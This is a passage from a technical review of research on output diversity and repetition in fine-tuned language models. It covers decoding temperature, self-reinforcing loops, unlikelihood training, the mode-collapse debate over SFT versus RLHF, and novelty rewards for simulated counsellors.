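The gradient is the same for transcripts, so memorisation, slow learning and forgetting can all occur there too, but the effect is much less likely to be the same size as in these experiments. Human replies to similar contexts vary more than a language model's answers, so training on human replies should push less consistently toward one style. Some of the narrowing on Alpaca may even be faithful imitation, since a model wrote the answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared each model with its starting point but not with the training data or with people, so their results don't measure how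 much of the lost variety a good imitator should have kept.

Conversations also raise problems that single instructions do not, such as inferring who the speaker is from the history. None of the altered losses addresses this directly. A flatter distribution might make every simulated tutor joke a little more often, but it would not produce a tutor who jokes in half of all turns.

### Adding variety only where the next word is uncertain

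Rewarding entropy at every token creates mistakes, because some words have only one sensible continuation. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) therefore adds a penalty, (p_k − ½)², only where the two most likely tokens together hold relatively little probability, which is about 30 percent of positions in its best setting. The penalty slows the approach to certainty but does not prevent it, because the combined loss for a single recorded answer is still lowest when p_k is 1. When p_k is 0.9, the push towards certainty is 28 percent of its usual size. On competition maths problems, Self-BLEU was 43.1 with cross-entropy and 35.6 with the penalty added.

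*Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CurioSFT, which also trains the model to match a higher-temperature copy of itself. The method raises the temperature most where the next token is already uncertain, and very little for names and numbers. Average token entropy was 0.15 nats in the base model, 0.31 after ordinary SFT and 0.43 after CurioSFT, so even ordinary SFT increased entropy in this case. The base model specialised in maths, and the fine-tuning data consisted of long worked answers from a different model, which may have introduced patterns the base model seldom used.

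Both groups studied maths, where variety is useful for finding a correct answer. Their methods also use the model's uncertainty to decide where to add variety. If a tutoring model has become certain to ask a question where a human might have joked, neither method would add much variety there.

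## Why generated conversations repeat themselves

A model that has learned the human mix of replies almost perfectly can still repeat itself in conversation. Developers often sample from it at a temperature below 1, which favours the most common replies. The model also continues from its own earlier turns, whereas in training it continued from turns that people wrote, so its errors become part of the input for everything that follows.

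### Low temperatures and generic replies

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 also makes repetition more likely, because it changes the tutors' 40/30/20/10 mix to about 53/30/13/3. If the model draws each turn independently, the chance that two consecutive turns match rises from 30 to 39 percent. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this chance the collision probability.

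Low temperatures cause more repetition when the right reply depends on details that the model cannot work out. Suppose human tutors ask "What should we do next?" 30 percent of the time and otherwise give whichever of five equally common hints fits the student's mistake. A model that can't identify the mistake minimizes its loss by assigning a probability of 14 percent to each hint and 30 percent to the generic question. Sampled at temperature 1, it asks the generic question as often as the tutors do. At temperature 0.5, it does so 48 percent of the time, and with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely option, it does so every time.

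This example follows a proof in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025). They also trained a small model on walks through a network with a five-way fork, where one branch led to the goal. At the fork, the walks in the training data took the correct branch 70 percent of the time and returned to the start 30 percent of the time. The model could not learn which branch was correct. With greedy decoding, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the fork, and reached the goal in 5 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for picking a branch at random.

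The same arithmetic may explain why early neural conversation models so often answered "I don't know", which fits almost any question, while each informative reply fits only a few. This problem led Li, Galley and colleagues to propose distinct-n in 2015. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to "neural text degeneration", their term for the generic and repetitive text that language models produce when a system searches for likely output.

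In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much of this repetition comes from decoding. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from other articles. With greedy decoding, 44.2 percent of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats. With top-p at 0.9, the figure was 1.4 percent, close to the 1.1 percent in the human text.

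Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They fine-tuned a model on ConvAI2, a set of chats in which people played assigned characters, and sorted the vocabulary into four groups by how often people used each word. The table shows the percentage of words from each group.

| Who writes the reply | Most frequent words | Medium | Rare | Rarest |
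|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Model, greedy decoding | 49.1 | 28.2 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Model, top-p at 0.5 | 42.5 | 32.2 | 18.0 | 7.2 |
| Model, plain sampling | 39.4 | 30.2 | 20.1 | 10.1 |

With plain sampling, the model matched people to within a percentage point in every group, so SFT had preserved the overall balance between common and rare words, and greedy decoding distorted it. Plain sampling lowered the word overlap with the recorded human replies from 0.199 to 0.141, but that score rewards safe guesses, so it is a poor reason to prefer greedy decoding in a model meant to imitate people. The model wrote each reply after a human conversation history, so this test does not show what happens when it continues from its own turns.

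### Continuing from its own turns

Suppose a simulated tutor has a 2 percent chance in each turn of saying something no human tutor would. If these errors are independent, the chance of no errors in t turns is 0.98ᵗ, which falls below one half at the 35th turn. With a 1 percent error rate, this happens at the 69th turn. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) starts from this formula, then shows that the error rate does not stay constant.

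In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then checked its accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters that were almost perfect when the history was correct.

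Qwen3 models that worked through each step before answering were not affected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that either reinforcement learning trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern, or the models relied less on earlier turns because they worked out each answer from scratch. The experiment concerns arithmetic mistakes, but a model that continues a pattern of errors might also continue a pattern of questions.

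In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models write the next reply in real chatbot conversations, using either the full history or a version with each earlier chatbot reply cut to a one-sentence summary. With the summaries, the models' replies were often as good or better, and the median reply was about 25 percent shorter. With the full history, models sometimes rehashed earlier replies instead of answering the new request. Other chatbots had written those earlier replies in the main experiment, so a model can copy text it did not write.

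Errors do not always build up. Xu and colleagues discuss an earlier study by He and colleagues, in which language models wrote good text even after a repetitive passage of their own. That study used plain sampling, which can break a pattern by chance.

A model's own turns can also mislead it about the other person. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once that guess is in the conversation, the model treats it as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) traces such delusions to hidden factors that affected both what the recorded person did and what happened next.

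Take the supporters on video calls from the previous section. Suppose half the callers look upset, and supporters ask a question in 80 percent of turns with them and 20 percent of turns with calm callers. A model that can't see the caller asks a question in its first turn half the time. In the transcripts, a first question means an 80 percent chance that the caller is upset, so the model asks another one with probability

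0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

But the model asked its first question by chance, so the question revealed nothing about the caller. The human supporters also follow one question with another question 68 percent of the time. The model therefore repeats itself no more than they do overall, but it does so with the wrong callers. *Shaking the foundations* notes that the problem shrinks when the input reveals the hidden factor, as it would if callers said how they felt.

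### How one repetition leads to the next

Xu and colleagues fed their model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row to measure how repetition changes its probabilities. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the words. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off, even when the sentence was a string of random words. Sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability gained the most, which makes its own output especially prone to repetition.

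Such self-reinforcement can be a correct inference from the training data. Suppose a speaker normally repeats an opening phrase in the next turn 10 percent of the time, and keeps repeating it with the same probability. One transcript in 1,000 is faulty and contains the opening phrase over and over. After n repeats, the chance of another is

(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1ⁿ⁺¹) / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1ⁿ).

| Repeats so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
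|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another repeat | 10% | 11% | 18% | 55% | 92% | 99% |

With plain sampling, a model that learned these probabilities exactly would get stuck in one conversation in 1,000. But suppose a small learning error raises the chance of each of the first three repeats to 30 percent. The model now reaches a third repeat in 2.7 percent of conversations instead of 0.2 percent. Half of those never recover, so it gets stuck more than 13 times as often as the exact model would.

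Low temperature has a similar effect. After two repeats, the phrase has a probability of 18 percent. If 41 other phrases share the rest equally, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of a third repeat to about two-thirds, and greedy decoding makes it certain.

In their network task, Pipis and colleagues found that when one training example in 1,000 was a faulty one that looped endlessly, the model's probability of going back to the start rose toward 1 as it kept looping. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

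Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the self-reinforcement effect by fine-tuning the model on artificially repeated sentences to give each copy half the probability of the one before. Under greedy decoding, repeated four-word sequences fell from 44.2 to 22.0 percent, and repeated sentences from 14.5 to 2.9 percent. Self-reinforcement therefore seems to explain most of the repeated sentences, but much of the shorter repetition remained.

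### Imperfect imitation

A model can repeat itself more than its teacher even when both use the same decoding settings, so decoding cannot explain the difference. Pipis and colleagues tested reasoning models on competition maths problems with greedy decoding, and counted a response as looping if the same sequence of length 30 appeared at least 20 times. QwQ-32B looped in 4 percent of its responses, while OpenThinker3-1.5B, a much smaller model trained to imitate it, looped in 30 percent. The smaller model looped in 51 percent of its responses to hard problems and 13 percent of its responses to easy ones, which fits the idea that models fall back on an easy, repeatable step when they haven't learned the right one.

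Small errors can also persist through a whole text. In a version of the network task where all five branches were equally likely, the trained model assigned each one a probability of roughly 15 to 25 percent instead of exactly 20. The branch it rated most likely was the same on consecutive visits to the fork 80 percent of the time. The second most likely branch was the same 60 percent of the time, even though greedy decoding never chose it, so the model was not just copying its last choice. A simulated tutor with this fault might use questions slightly too often throughout one lesson and hints slightly too often throughout another. Its overall mix of moves could be right even though each lesson was too uniform.

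Raising the temperature stopped most of the looping in both tasks. But in a version that let walkers explore wrong branches, where the model had failed to learn the right branch, its walks at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

### What happens inside the model

Attention heads are parts of a network that draw information from earlier in the text. Some, called induction heads, find an earlier passage that matches the current one and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This helps a model follow examples in its prompt, but it also encourages copying. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "repetition neurons" that seem to amplify the signal from these heads. Neurons in the middle layers tend to detect a repeated pattern, and those near the output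 make the model more likely to continue it.

Experiments that change a network's internal activity give stronger evidence of what causes repetition. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports that activating internal features linked to repetition made models repeat themselves more. The effect was largest in GPT2-small and weaker in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

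Copying may keep a loop going without having started it. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave the base model Pythia-1.4B the openings of 16,000 human sentences, and 82 percent led to repetition under greedy decoding. They then put two copies of each repeated passage in a new prompt, which made the model continue with the same text. The model was confident from the first cycle when the repetition had arisen naturally, but its confidence started low and then climbed when the prompt contained the copies. Two attention heads were active in both cases, but in the natural case they reached full strength only after the text had begun to repeat. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first few repetitions trigger the copying mechanism.

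Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, found similar growth in models that listen and speak at the same time. They played these models recordings of people talking, for up to an hour. The word that came to dominate a loop was usually one the model had already begun to use more often, typically a short one such as "yeah" or "then". The more times they inserted the word "purple" into the context, the more the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

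Kim and colleagues then lowered the probability of recently used words and stopped the model from discarding the first entry in its memory, a loss they had linked to silence and gibberish. These changes required no retraining and reduced the share of conversations with sustained repetition from 65 percent to zero for one model and from 90 to 2.5 percent for another.

### The copycat problem in dialogue

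Transcripts may also teach a model to copy the speaker's previous move, as imitators do in the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* illustrates this problem with a driver waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. An imitator that always copies the driver's last action predicts every step correctly except the one where the light changes, but if it were driving, it would keep copying its own braking and never start moving.

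When the researchers predicted a simulated humanoid's next action from its past ones, the error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the imitator. Across six simulated robot tasks, the more predictable imitators tended to perform worse. Ordinary validation can miss this problem. In earlier studies, showing imitators more of the past improved their predictions of new expert actions but made their own behaviour worse. A simulated tutor could likewise have a low loss on real lessons and still go wrong in the lessons it generates.

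However, copying works less well as a shortcut in conversation. The emotional supporters in Zhan and colleagues' data reused a move in the next turn only 27 percent of the time, so copying the last move would usually be wrong. Copying works better for counsellors who paraphrase in nearly every turn, but in that case it is mostly an accurate imitation of what they do.

The decoding method also affects repetition. Suppose supporters repeat their last move 60 percent of the time, and a model learns only this pattern. With plain sampling, the model would use a move for 2.5 turns in a row on average, as the supporters do, but it would often switch at the wrong moment. It would never switch with greedy decoding. The copycat paper describes its method for imitators that output a single best action at each step, which is closer to greedy decoding.

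One remedy in driving is to hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples, according to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025). Hiding the history would be riskier in a conversation, because a tutor needs to remember what it has already explained. It is also unclear whether dialogue models have the copycat problem. An experimenter could test this by replacing a speaker's previous question with a hint, leaving the rest of the history unchanged, and measuring how much the model's next move changes. If it changed much more than a person's would, that would be evidence of copying.

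### Training against repetition

Unlikelihood training, which Li, Roller and colleagues adapted to dialogue, adds a penalty for unwanted tokens to the usual loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(human token) − α × Σ ln[1 − p(unwanted token)].

The first sum is the ordinary SFT loss on the recorded reply. The second penalizes unwanted tokens in a reply the model writes itself. A token is unwanted if it belongs to a word sequence that has already appeared in that reply. Another version of the penalty covers sequences copied from the conversation so far. α controls the strength of the penalty. An unwanted token adds 0.11 to the second sum if its probability is 0.1 but 2.30 if its probability is 0.9, so the penalty is largest when the model is most likely to repeat itself. Because the penalty applies to the model's own text, it also covers situations that never occur in the human transcripts.

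On ConvAI2 with greedy decoding, the share of repeated word sequences within a reply was 0.0210 after standard training, compared with 0.0004 for people. Penalizing both repetition within replies and copying from the context reduced it to 0.0023, still nearly six times the human rate. This also reduced copying by 69 percent and hardly changed perplexity. Penalizing only repetition within replies reduced the share of repeated sequences to 0.0005.

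These scores measure what the penalties target, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Human judges also preferred answers from a model trained this way, but on a different task, answering long questions. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to models with unlikelihood training, each copy still made the next one more likely, so the penalty had reduced repetition in the output without removing this self-reinforcement.

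### People repeat themselves too

Generated conversations should match the human rate of repetition, which is not zero. Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023), in *Attribution and Alignment*, studied telephone conversations and recordings of one person describing a route on a map to another. On average, a turn shared 13 percent of its words with any one of the nine turns before it. People reused their own words more than their partner's, but they reused their partner's phrases of two or more words more than their own. They were most likely to reuse a phrase soon after hearing it. Such reuse helps people agree on what to call things, and earlier studies link it to more successful communication.

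Molnar and colleagues then fine-tuned three kinds of model on these transcripts and generated the next turn after a human history with plain sampling. The models learned some of the same pattern, including the tendency to reuse recent phrases, but how well they matched people varied by model and between the two sets of recordings. In the telephone conversations, people were more likely to reuse longer phrases. The models instead tended to reuse phrases that had already come up several times, as one would expect from self-reinforcement.

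A penalty on all copying could remove repetition that people find useful. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations based on encyclopedia articles, 16 percent of the word sequences in people's replies came from the context. Li, Roller and colleagues' standard model copied 44 percent, and a penalty on copying lowered this to 23 percent, still above the human rate. A stronger penalty could have pushed it too low.

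### Loops with several possible causes

Arnesen and colleagues print a debate between two copies of their fully trained model about why a family in a short story is travelling through space. In its second speech, one debater begins a quotation from the story and then repeats "It's not big, but" dozens of times. The other debater finishes both of its speeches normally.

SFT on transcripts may have contributed to this loop, but the model had also been through several other kinds of training. It started as a version of Llama3-8B-Instruct that another company had adapted for much longer texts. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human and GPT-4 debates mixed with ordinary instruction examples, then ran several rounds of DPO to make its speeches more convincing to a judge model. The task also encourages copying, because the judge can read only the passages that debaters quote from a story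 of more than 10,000 tokens. It is impossible to tell from a single debate how often such loops occur.

*Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Tahir, 2024) compared three models fine-tuned on 1,160 therapy transcripts, all generated by a language model, with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Both versions tended to become repetitive as sessions grew longer, so training on the transcripts cannot be the only cause. But Tahir observed this by reading the sessions and did not measure whether the fine-tuned models repeated themselves more.

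The simulated patient may have made the repetition worse. It usually followed the therapist's lead and rarely resisted or misunderstood, so it did little to interrupt a pattern. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models became repetitive, after which each model kept producing text similar to what it had just received. A human partner would probably object or change the subject, so tests that pair two models may overstate how often a chatbot would get stuck with real users.

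To find the cause of the debater's loop, Arnesen and colleagues could run the same debates with the original instruction-tuned model and the versions after SFT and after DPO, each with greedy decoding and with plain sampling. If loops first became common after SFT and persisted under plain sampling, SFT would be the likely cause. If they appeared only with greedy decoding, changing the sampling settings might be enough to prevent them.

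## Whether supervised or preference training narrows output more

Most chatbots go through supervised fine-tuning first and preference training second, so narrow output in the finished model could come from either. Many models trained on transcripts start from an assistant that has already been through both stages, so they inherit the effects of both.

### The dispute over text-davinci-002

The argument began in November 2022 with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, written under the name janus. Janus compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, a later model tuned to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied almost every time, even at temperature 1, that there was no one answer. Many of the tokens in its replies had probabilities above 99 percent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and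 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

The narrowing differed from the effect of lowering the temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the model produced nonsense before it produced different answers. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, the model often returned to the same closing sentence.

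janus blamed RLHF. A model trained to predict text does best when it is as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and reward training has no such requirement. But several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and a correction now stands at the top of *Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labellers had given the highest rating. The post's examples were therefore evidence that a form of supervised training can narrow output severely.

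A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and it did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model davinci's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the supervised or RLHF models. janus had noticed that text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about a Google chatbot with the narrator leaving. In the follow-up, davinci ended six of ten completions that way too, although the low temperature of 0.3 probably contributed.

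The follow-up tested few prompts, and one commenter objected to its measure, the entropy of the next token. This measure can miss repetition, because a model could vary its words at every step and still tell the same story. For example, OpenAI had once trained a model to write positive text, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties. The commenter also found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's. Neither post could separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because OpenAI had published few details of either.

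### The two positions

The case against preference training begins with its objective. SFT has its lowest loss when the model reproduces the human mixture of replies. Preference training scores each reply separately, so a reply earns nothing for differing from the model's other replies. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

new(reply) ∝ old(reply) × exp(reward / β).

Suppose human raters prefer a tutor's question to any other move 55 percent of the time and have no preference among the rest. A standard reward model would score questions higher by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, questions would rise from 40 to 97 percent of the tutor's turns, compared with only 45 percent if β were 1. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead the model to ask a question on almost every turn, even if training works perfectly. If models also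 lose most of their variety at this stage in practice, preference training is the main cause. The overview page *Generative AI mode collapse* takes this view and describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of methods like RLHF.

Critics of SFT accept this mathematics but dispute that SFT data contains the human mixture. Developers often keep only the best replies or have another model write them. Suppose raters give top marks to 60 percent of a tutor's hints, 20 percent of questions, 20 percent of praise and 5 percent of jokes. A model that perfectly imitates only the top-rated turns will use 59 percent hints, 26 percent questions, 13 percent praise and 2 percent jokes. Its entropy will be 1.00 nats, compared with 1.28 for the human tutors. Filtering multiplies each move's frequency by its acceptance rate, just as reward training multiplies it by exp(reward / β). SFT on top-rated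 samples, as with text-davinci-002, is therefore partly a form of preference training.

On this view, preference training starts with a model that is already narrow, and the KL penalty limits further change. The follow-up post argued that the penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy close to the base model's, while ordinary SFT has no such penalty. But in Kirk and colleagues' recipe, the penalty measures distance from the SFT model, so it can limit further narrowing but also discourages the model from recovering variety that SFT removed.

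Both positions could be partly right. They differ on how much variety remains after each training stage, and on whether the objective or the data reduces it.

### Before and after preference training

Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiment gives fairly clean evidence that RLHF narrows output more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then trained a reward model for RLHF on about 64,000 human comparisons. The RLHF model's summaries of each post were much more alike than the SFT model's. Differences in prompts or sampling can't explain this, because they sampled both models on the same posts at the same temperature.

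They also tried using the reward model without reinforcement learning. The SFT model wrote 16 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT output, or more so. So using a reward model does not by itself explain the small loss of variety across posts under RLHF.

Another result does not fit the formula above. A stronger KL penalty reduced the variety of summaries for each post, when it should have preserved more of the SFT model's variety. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which these runs may not have reached.

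The main comparison leaves out the base model, so it does not show how much variety SFT had already removed. In initial tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the SFT and RLHF models. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long replies. Unlike in the main comparison, a language model had written the SFT answers for that task, so SFT may have left less variety for RLHF to remove.

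Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared simulated populations with real ones. They had models simulate 150 people and asked each simulated person twice which colour they most associated with each of 199 words. Their score measures the gap between how much choices vary between people and how much one person's two choices vary. Real people scored 15.82, and every model scored lower. Preference-trained models scored on average 0.495 lower than their counterparts without it, only 3 percent of the human score, so preference training explains little of the shortfall on this task.

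In a second task, people and models judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. Among people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Among the models, preference training lowered it by 0.079, which is a larger effect relative to the human figures.

These comparisons also provide little evidence about SFT, because four of the five models that Murthy and colleagues call "non-aligned" were already instruction-tuned, and one of those four had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The fifth, the Llama 2 base model, gave too many invalid answers to be included.

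*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs, a distinction needed for the wedding-party example. SFT and reward-based training affected the two kinds differently, so which stage appears responsible for the narrowing can depend on which kind is measured.

### One model family, stage by stage

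By 2026, research groups had attributed the loss of diversity to different training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites O'Mahony and colleagues as attributing it to the reward step on creative tasks, and another group as attributing it to DPO in storytelling. For reasoning, the evidence pointed to SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) found that as SFT raised a model's accuracy on a single attempt, its chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts fell, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse the drop.

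Karouzos and colleagues traced these effects in Olmo 3, whose developers released its training data and the model from each stage. All versions had 7 billion parameters and came from the same base model. Each wrote 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, including maths, summarization and stories. The table shows the average distance in meaning between replies to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's average.

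| Version | Source of SFT data | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Two reasoning models | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | Several sources, including GPT-4 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | – | – | 93 |

In the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, SFT accounts for almost all of the loss. In the Instruct version, SFT accounts for 38 points and DPO for another 23. But the developers made the Instruct version by further fine-tuning the Think version's SFT model, and that round of SFT increased variety from 38 to 62 percent. The same kind of training can therefore widen or narrow output, depending on the data and the starting model.

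Measuring losses in points also makes whichever stage comes first look more responsible. If variety started at 100 points and two stages each halved it, the first would remove 50 points and the second only 25. DPO removed 37 percent of the variety left after SFT in the Instruct version and 11 percent in the Think version. On this evidence, SFT can cause most of the loss when its data is narrow, and DPO can still remove a large share of what remains.

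RL-Zero is weak evidence that preference training preserves variety. It kept 93 percent of the base model's variety, but its rewards came mostly from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer was correct, rather than human preferences. Its variants also answered only 50 to 61 percent of school maths problems correctly, compared with 93 percent for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the loss of diversity. Their results fit that explanation, but the two main versions differed in starting point and preference data as well as SFT data. Schaffelder and Gatt found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from several sources preserved more of a model's breadth of output, which gives the explanation some independent support. Neither result shows that SFT on human replies would cause a similar loss.

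Some of the loss was also an improvement, because it removed mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated variety among correct answers from variety due to mistakes. Less than 10 percent of the lost variety was among correct answers on one coding test, compared with 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions. But losing the mistakes would also be a failure for a simulated student, because real students make them.

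### Measures, prompts and temperature

Post-training can make wording more varied while making meaning less so. On a story-writing task, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think version, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only wording would have suggested that training widened the model's range. Even a score for meaning can fail to detect that stories share a plot. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) reports narrowing in stories' emotional arcs and types of opening, even after training designed to preserve diversity.

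Sampling at a low temperature can exaggerate differences in variety between models. Suppose a base model has the human tutors' 40/30/20/10 mixture of moves and a trained model has the collapsed 70/20/8/2 mixture. At temperature 1, two replies are different moves 70 percent of the time for the base model and 46 percent for the trained model, so the trained model keeps 66 percent of the base model's variety. At temperature 0.6, the figures are 64 and 24 percent, so it appears to keep only 37 percent. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every version at 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1. Using one temperature makes the comparison consistent, but the measured losses of variety might be smaller at temperature 1.

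The format of the prompt is another possible cause. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that chat templates, the markers separating a user's turn from the assistant's, can reduce diversity on their own. To test a different part of the format, they had the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell but variety hardly changed, so reasoning first did not make the answers alike.

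Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that neither instruction tuning nor RLHF worsens one kind of narrowing, the overuse of stylistic features such as headers, lists and "in conclusion". For each of 24 features, Mahapatra divided how often it appeared in model output by how often it appeared in samples of human-written text, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. The table gives the average ratio for four pairs of models.

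| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.25), but tuning may still have had an effect. The average rose in three of the four pairs and nearly tripled in a typical pair. The test had little chance of detecting such changes because a few extreme features dominate each average. Headers, for example, account for more than 80 percent of the tuned OLMo model's score. The Mistral comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, since Mahapatra compared version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

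The human samples are also a poor baseline, because they covered many kinds of document, while all 15 prompts requested essays on subjects such as remote work and climate change. People writing essays would probably use "in conclusion" more often than people writing code or emails. Mahapatra gives this change of context as part of the explanation, but without human essays on the same subjects, the experiment cannot show how much of the excess is a fault in the models, so it does little to settle which stage narrows output.

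### What this means for models trained on transcripts

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model only on unfiltered human conversations. Kirk and colleagues came closest with human-written summaries, but they used a filtered dataset and did not report the base model's diversity. The 62 percent loss in the Think version is a poor predictor of the loss from training on transcripts, because its training data came from two related models, while a large collection of transcripts contains replies from many people.

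SFT on transcripts can still narrow output through memorisation, gaps in the data or forgetting. But a model that exactly imitated unfiltered transcripts would reproduce their mix of human responses. That advantage shrinks when developers keep only highly rated conversations or have a language model rewrite the turns, as Wang and colleagues did with their counselling data.

The effect of SFT also depends on the starting model. If that model has already been through preference training, its output may be narrow before SFT, and SFT may widen it, as the second round did for Olmo 3. To separate the effects of SFT from those of the starting model, an experimenter could fine-tune a base model and its preference-trained version on the same unedited transcripts, sample from both at temperature 1, and compare the outputs with held-out human conversations. Giving both models the same preference training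 afterwards would show what that stage adds.

Preference training after SFT does not always narrow a model's output further. DPO made the wording of DIAL's simulator more varied because the simulator was rewarded for resembling real users. An ordinary reward for helpfulness would not have this effect, because an unhelpful reply gets a low score even if real people often give it.

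## Restoring human variety after fine-tuning

DIAL's preference training made simulated users' wording more varied because it rewarded them for resembling real people. Changing the training loss or penalizing repeated phrases also adds variety, but these methods act on tokens. A model can vary its words and still make the same conversational move in every turn. Other methods target the moves themselves or the whole range of human replies.

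### Rewarding a change of move

Zhan and colleagues trained models to change tactics from one turn to the next. Their method, Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training (MINT), uses reinforcement learning. The model reads a conversation and writes eight candidate replies. A reward model, trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies, scores the quality of each one, and the tactic taggers count how many of its sentences use each of the ten tactics. The novelty reward is the KL divergence between the tactics in the new reply and those in the previous supporter turn:

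novelty = Σ new(k) × ln [new(k) / previous(k)],

where new(k) and previous(k) are tactic k's shares of all the tactics counted in each turn. MINT adds 0.1 to every count first, so an unused tactic does not make the divergence infinite.

If the previous turn had one sentence of validation and one of advice, a reply with the same two tactics has a novelty of 0. Replacing the validation with a question raises the novelty to 0.80, and replacing both sentences with new tactics raises it to 1.60. MINT rescales quality and novelty to a range of 0 to 1 within each group of eight replies, adds them, and makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

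This reward does not account for how often people repeat a tactic. The rescaling always gives the most novel of the eight replies a full point for novelty, even if all eight already differ from the previous turn as much as a person's reply would.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. As before, the stickiness expected by chance is roughly the average tactic's frequency. A judge model scored empathy from 1 to 5.

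| Who writes the supporter's turns | Words per turn | Frequency of average tactic | Stickiness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 20.6 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 2.90 |
| Untrained model | 75.0 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Untrained model, shown the tactics already used | 73.2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.78 |
| Rewarded for quality only | 205.0 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Quality and token entropy | 148.8 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 4.58 |
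| Quality and novelty | 169.6 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
| Quality and breadth within a turn | 196.9 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 3.49 |

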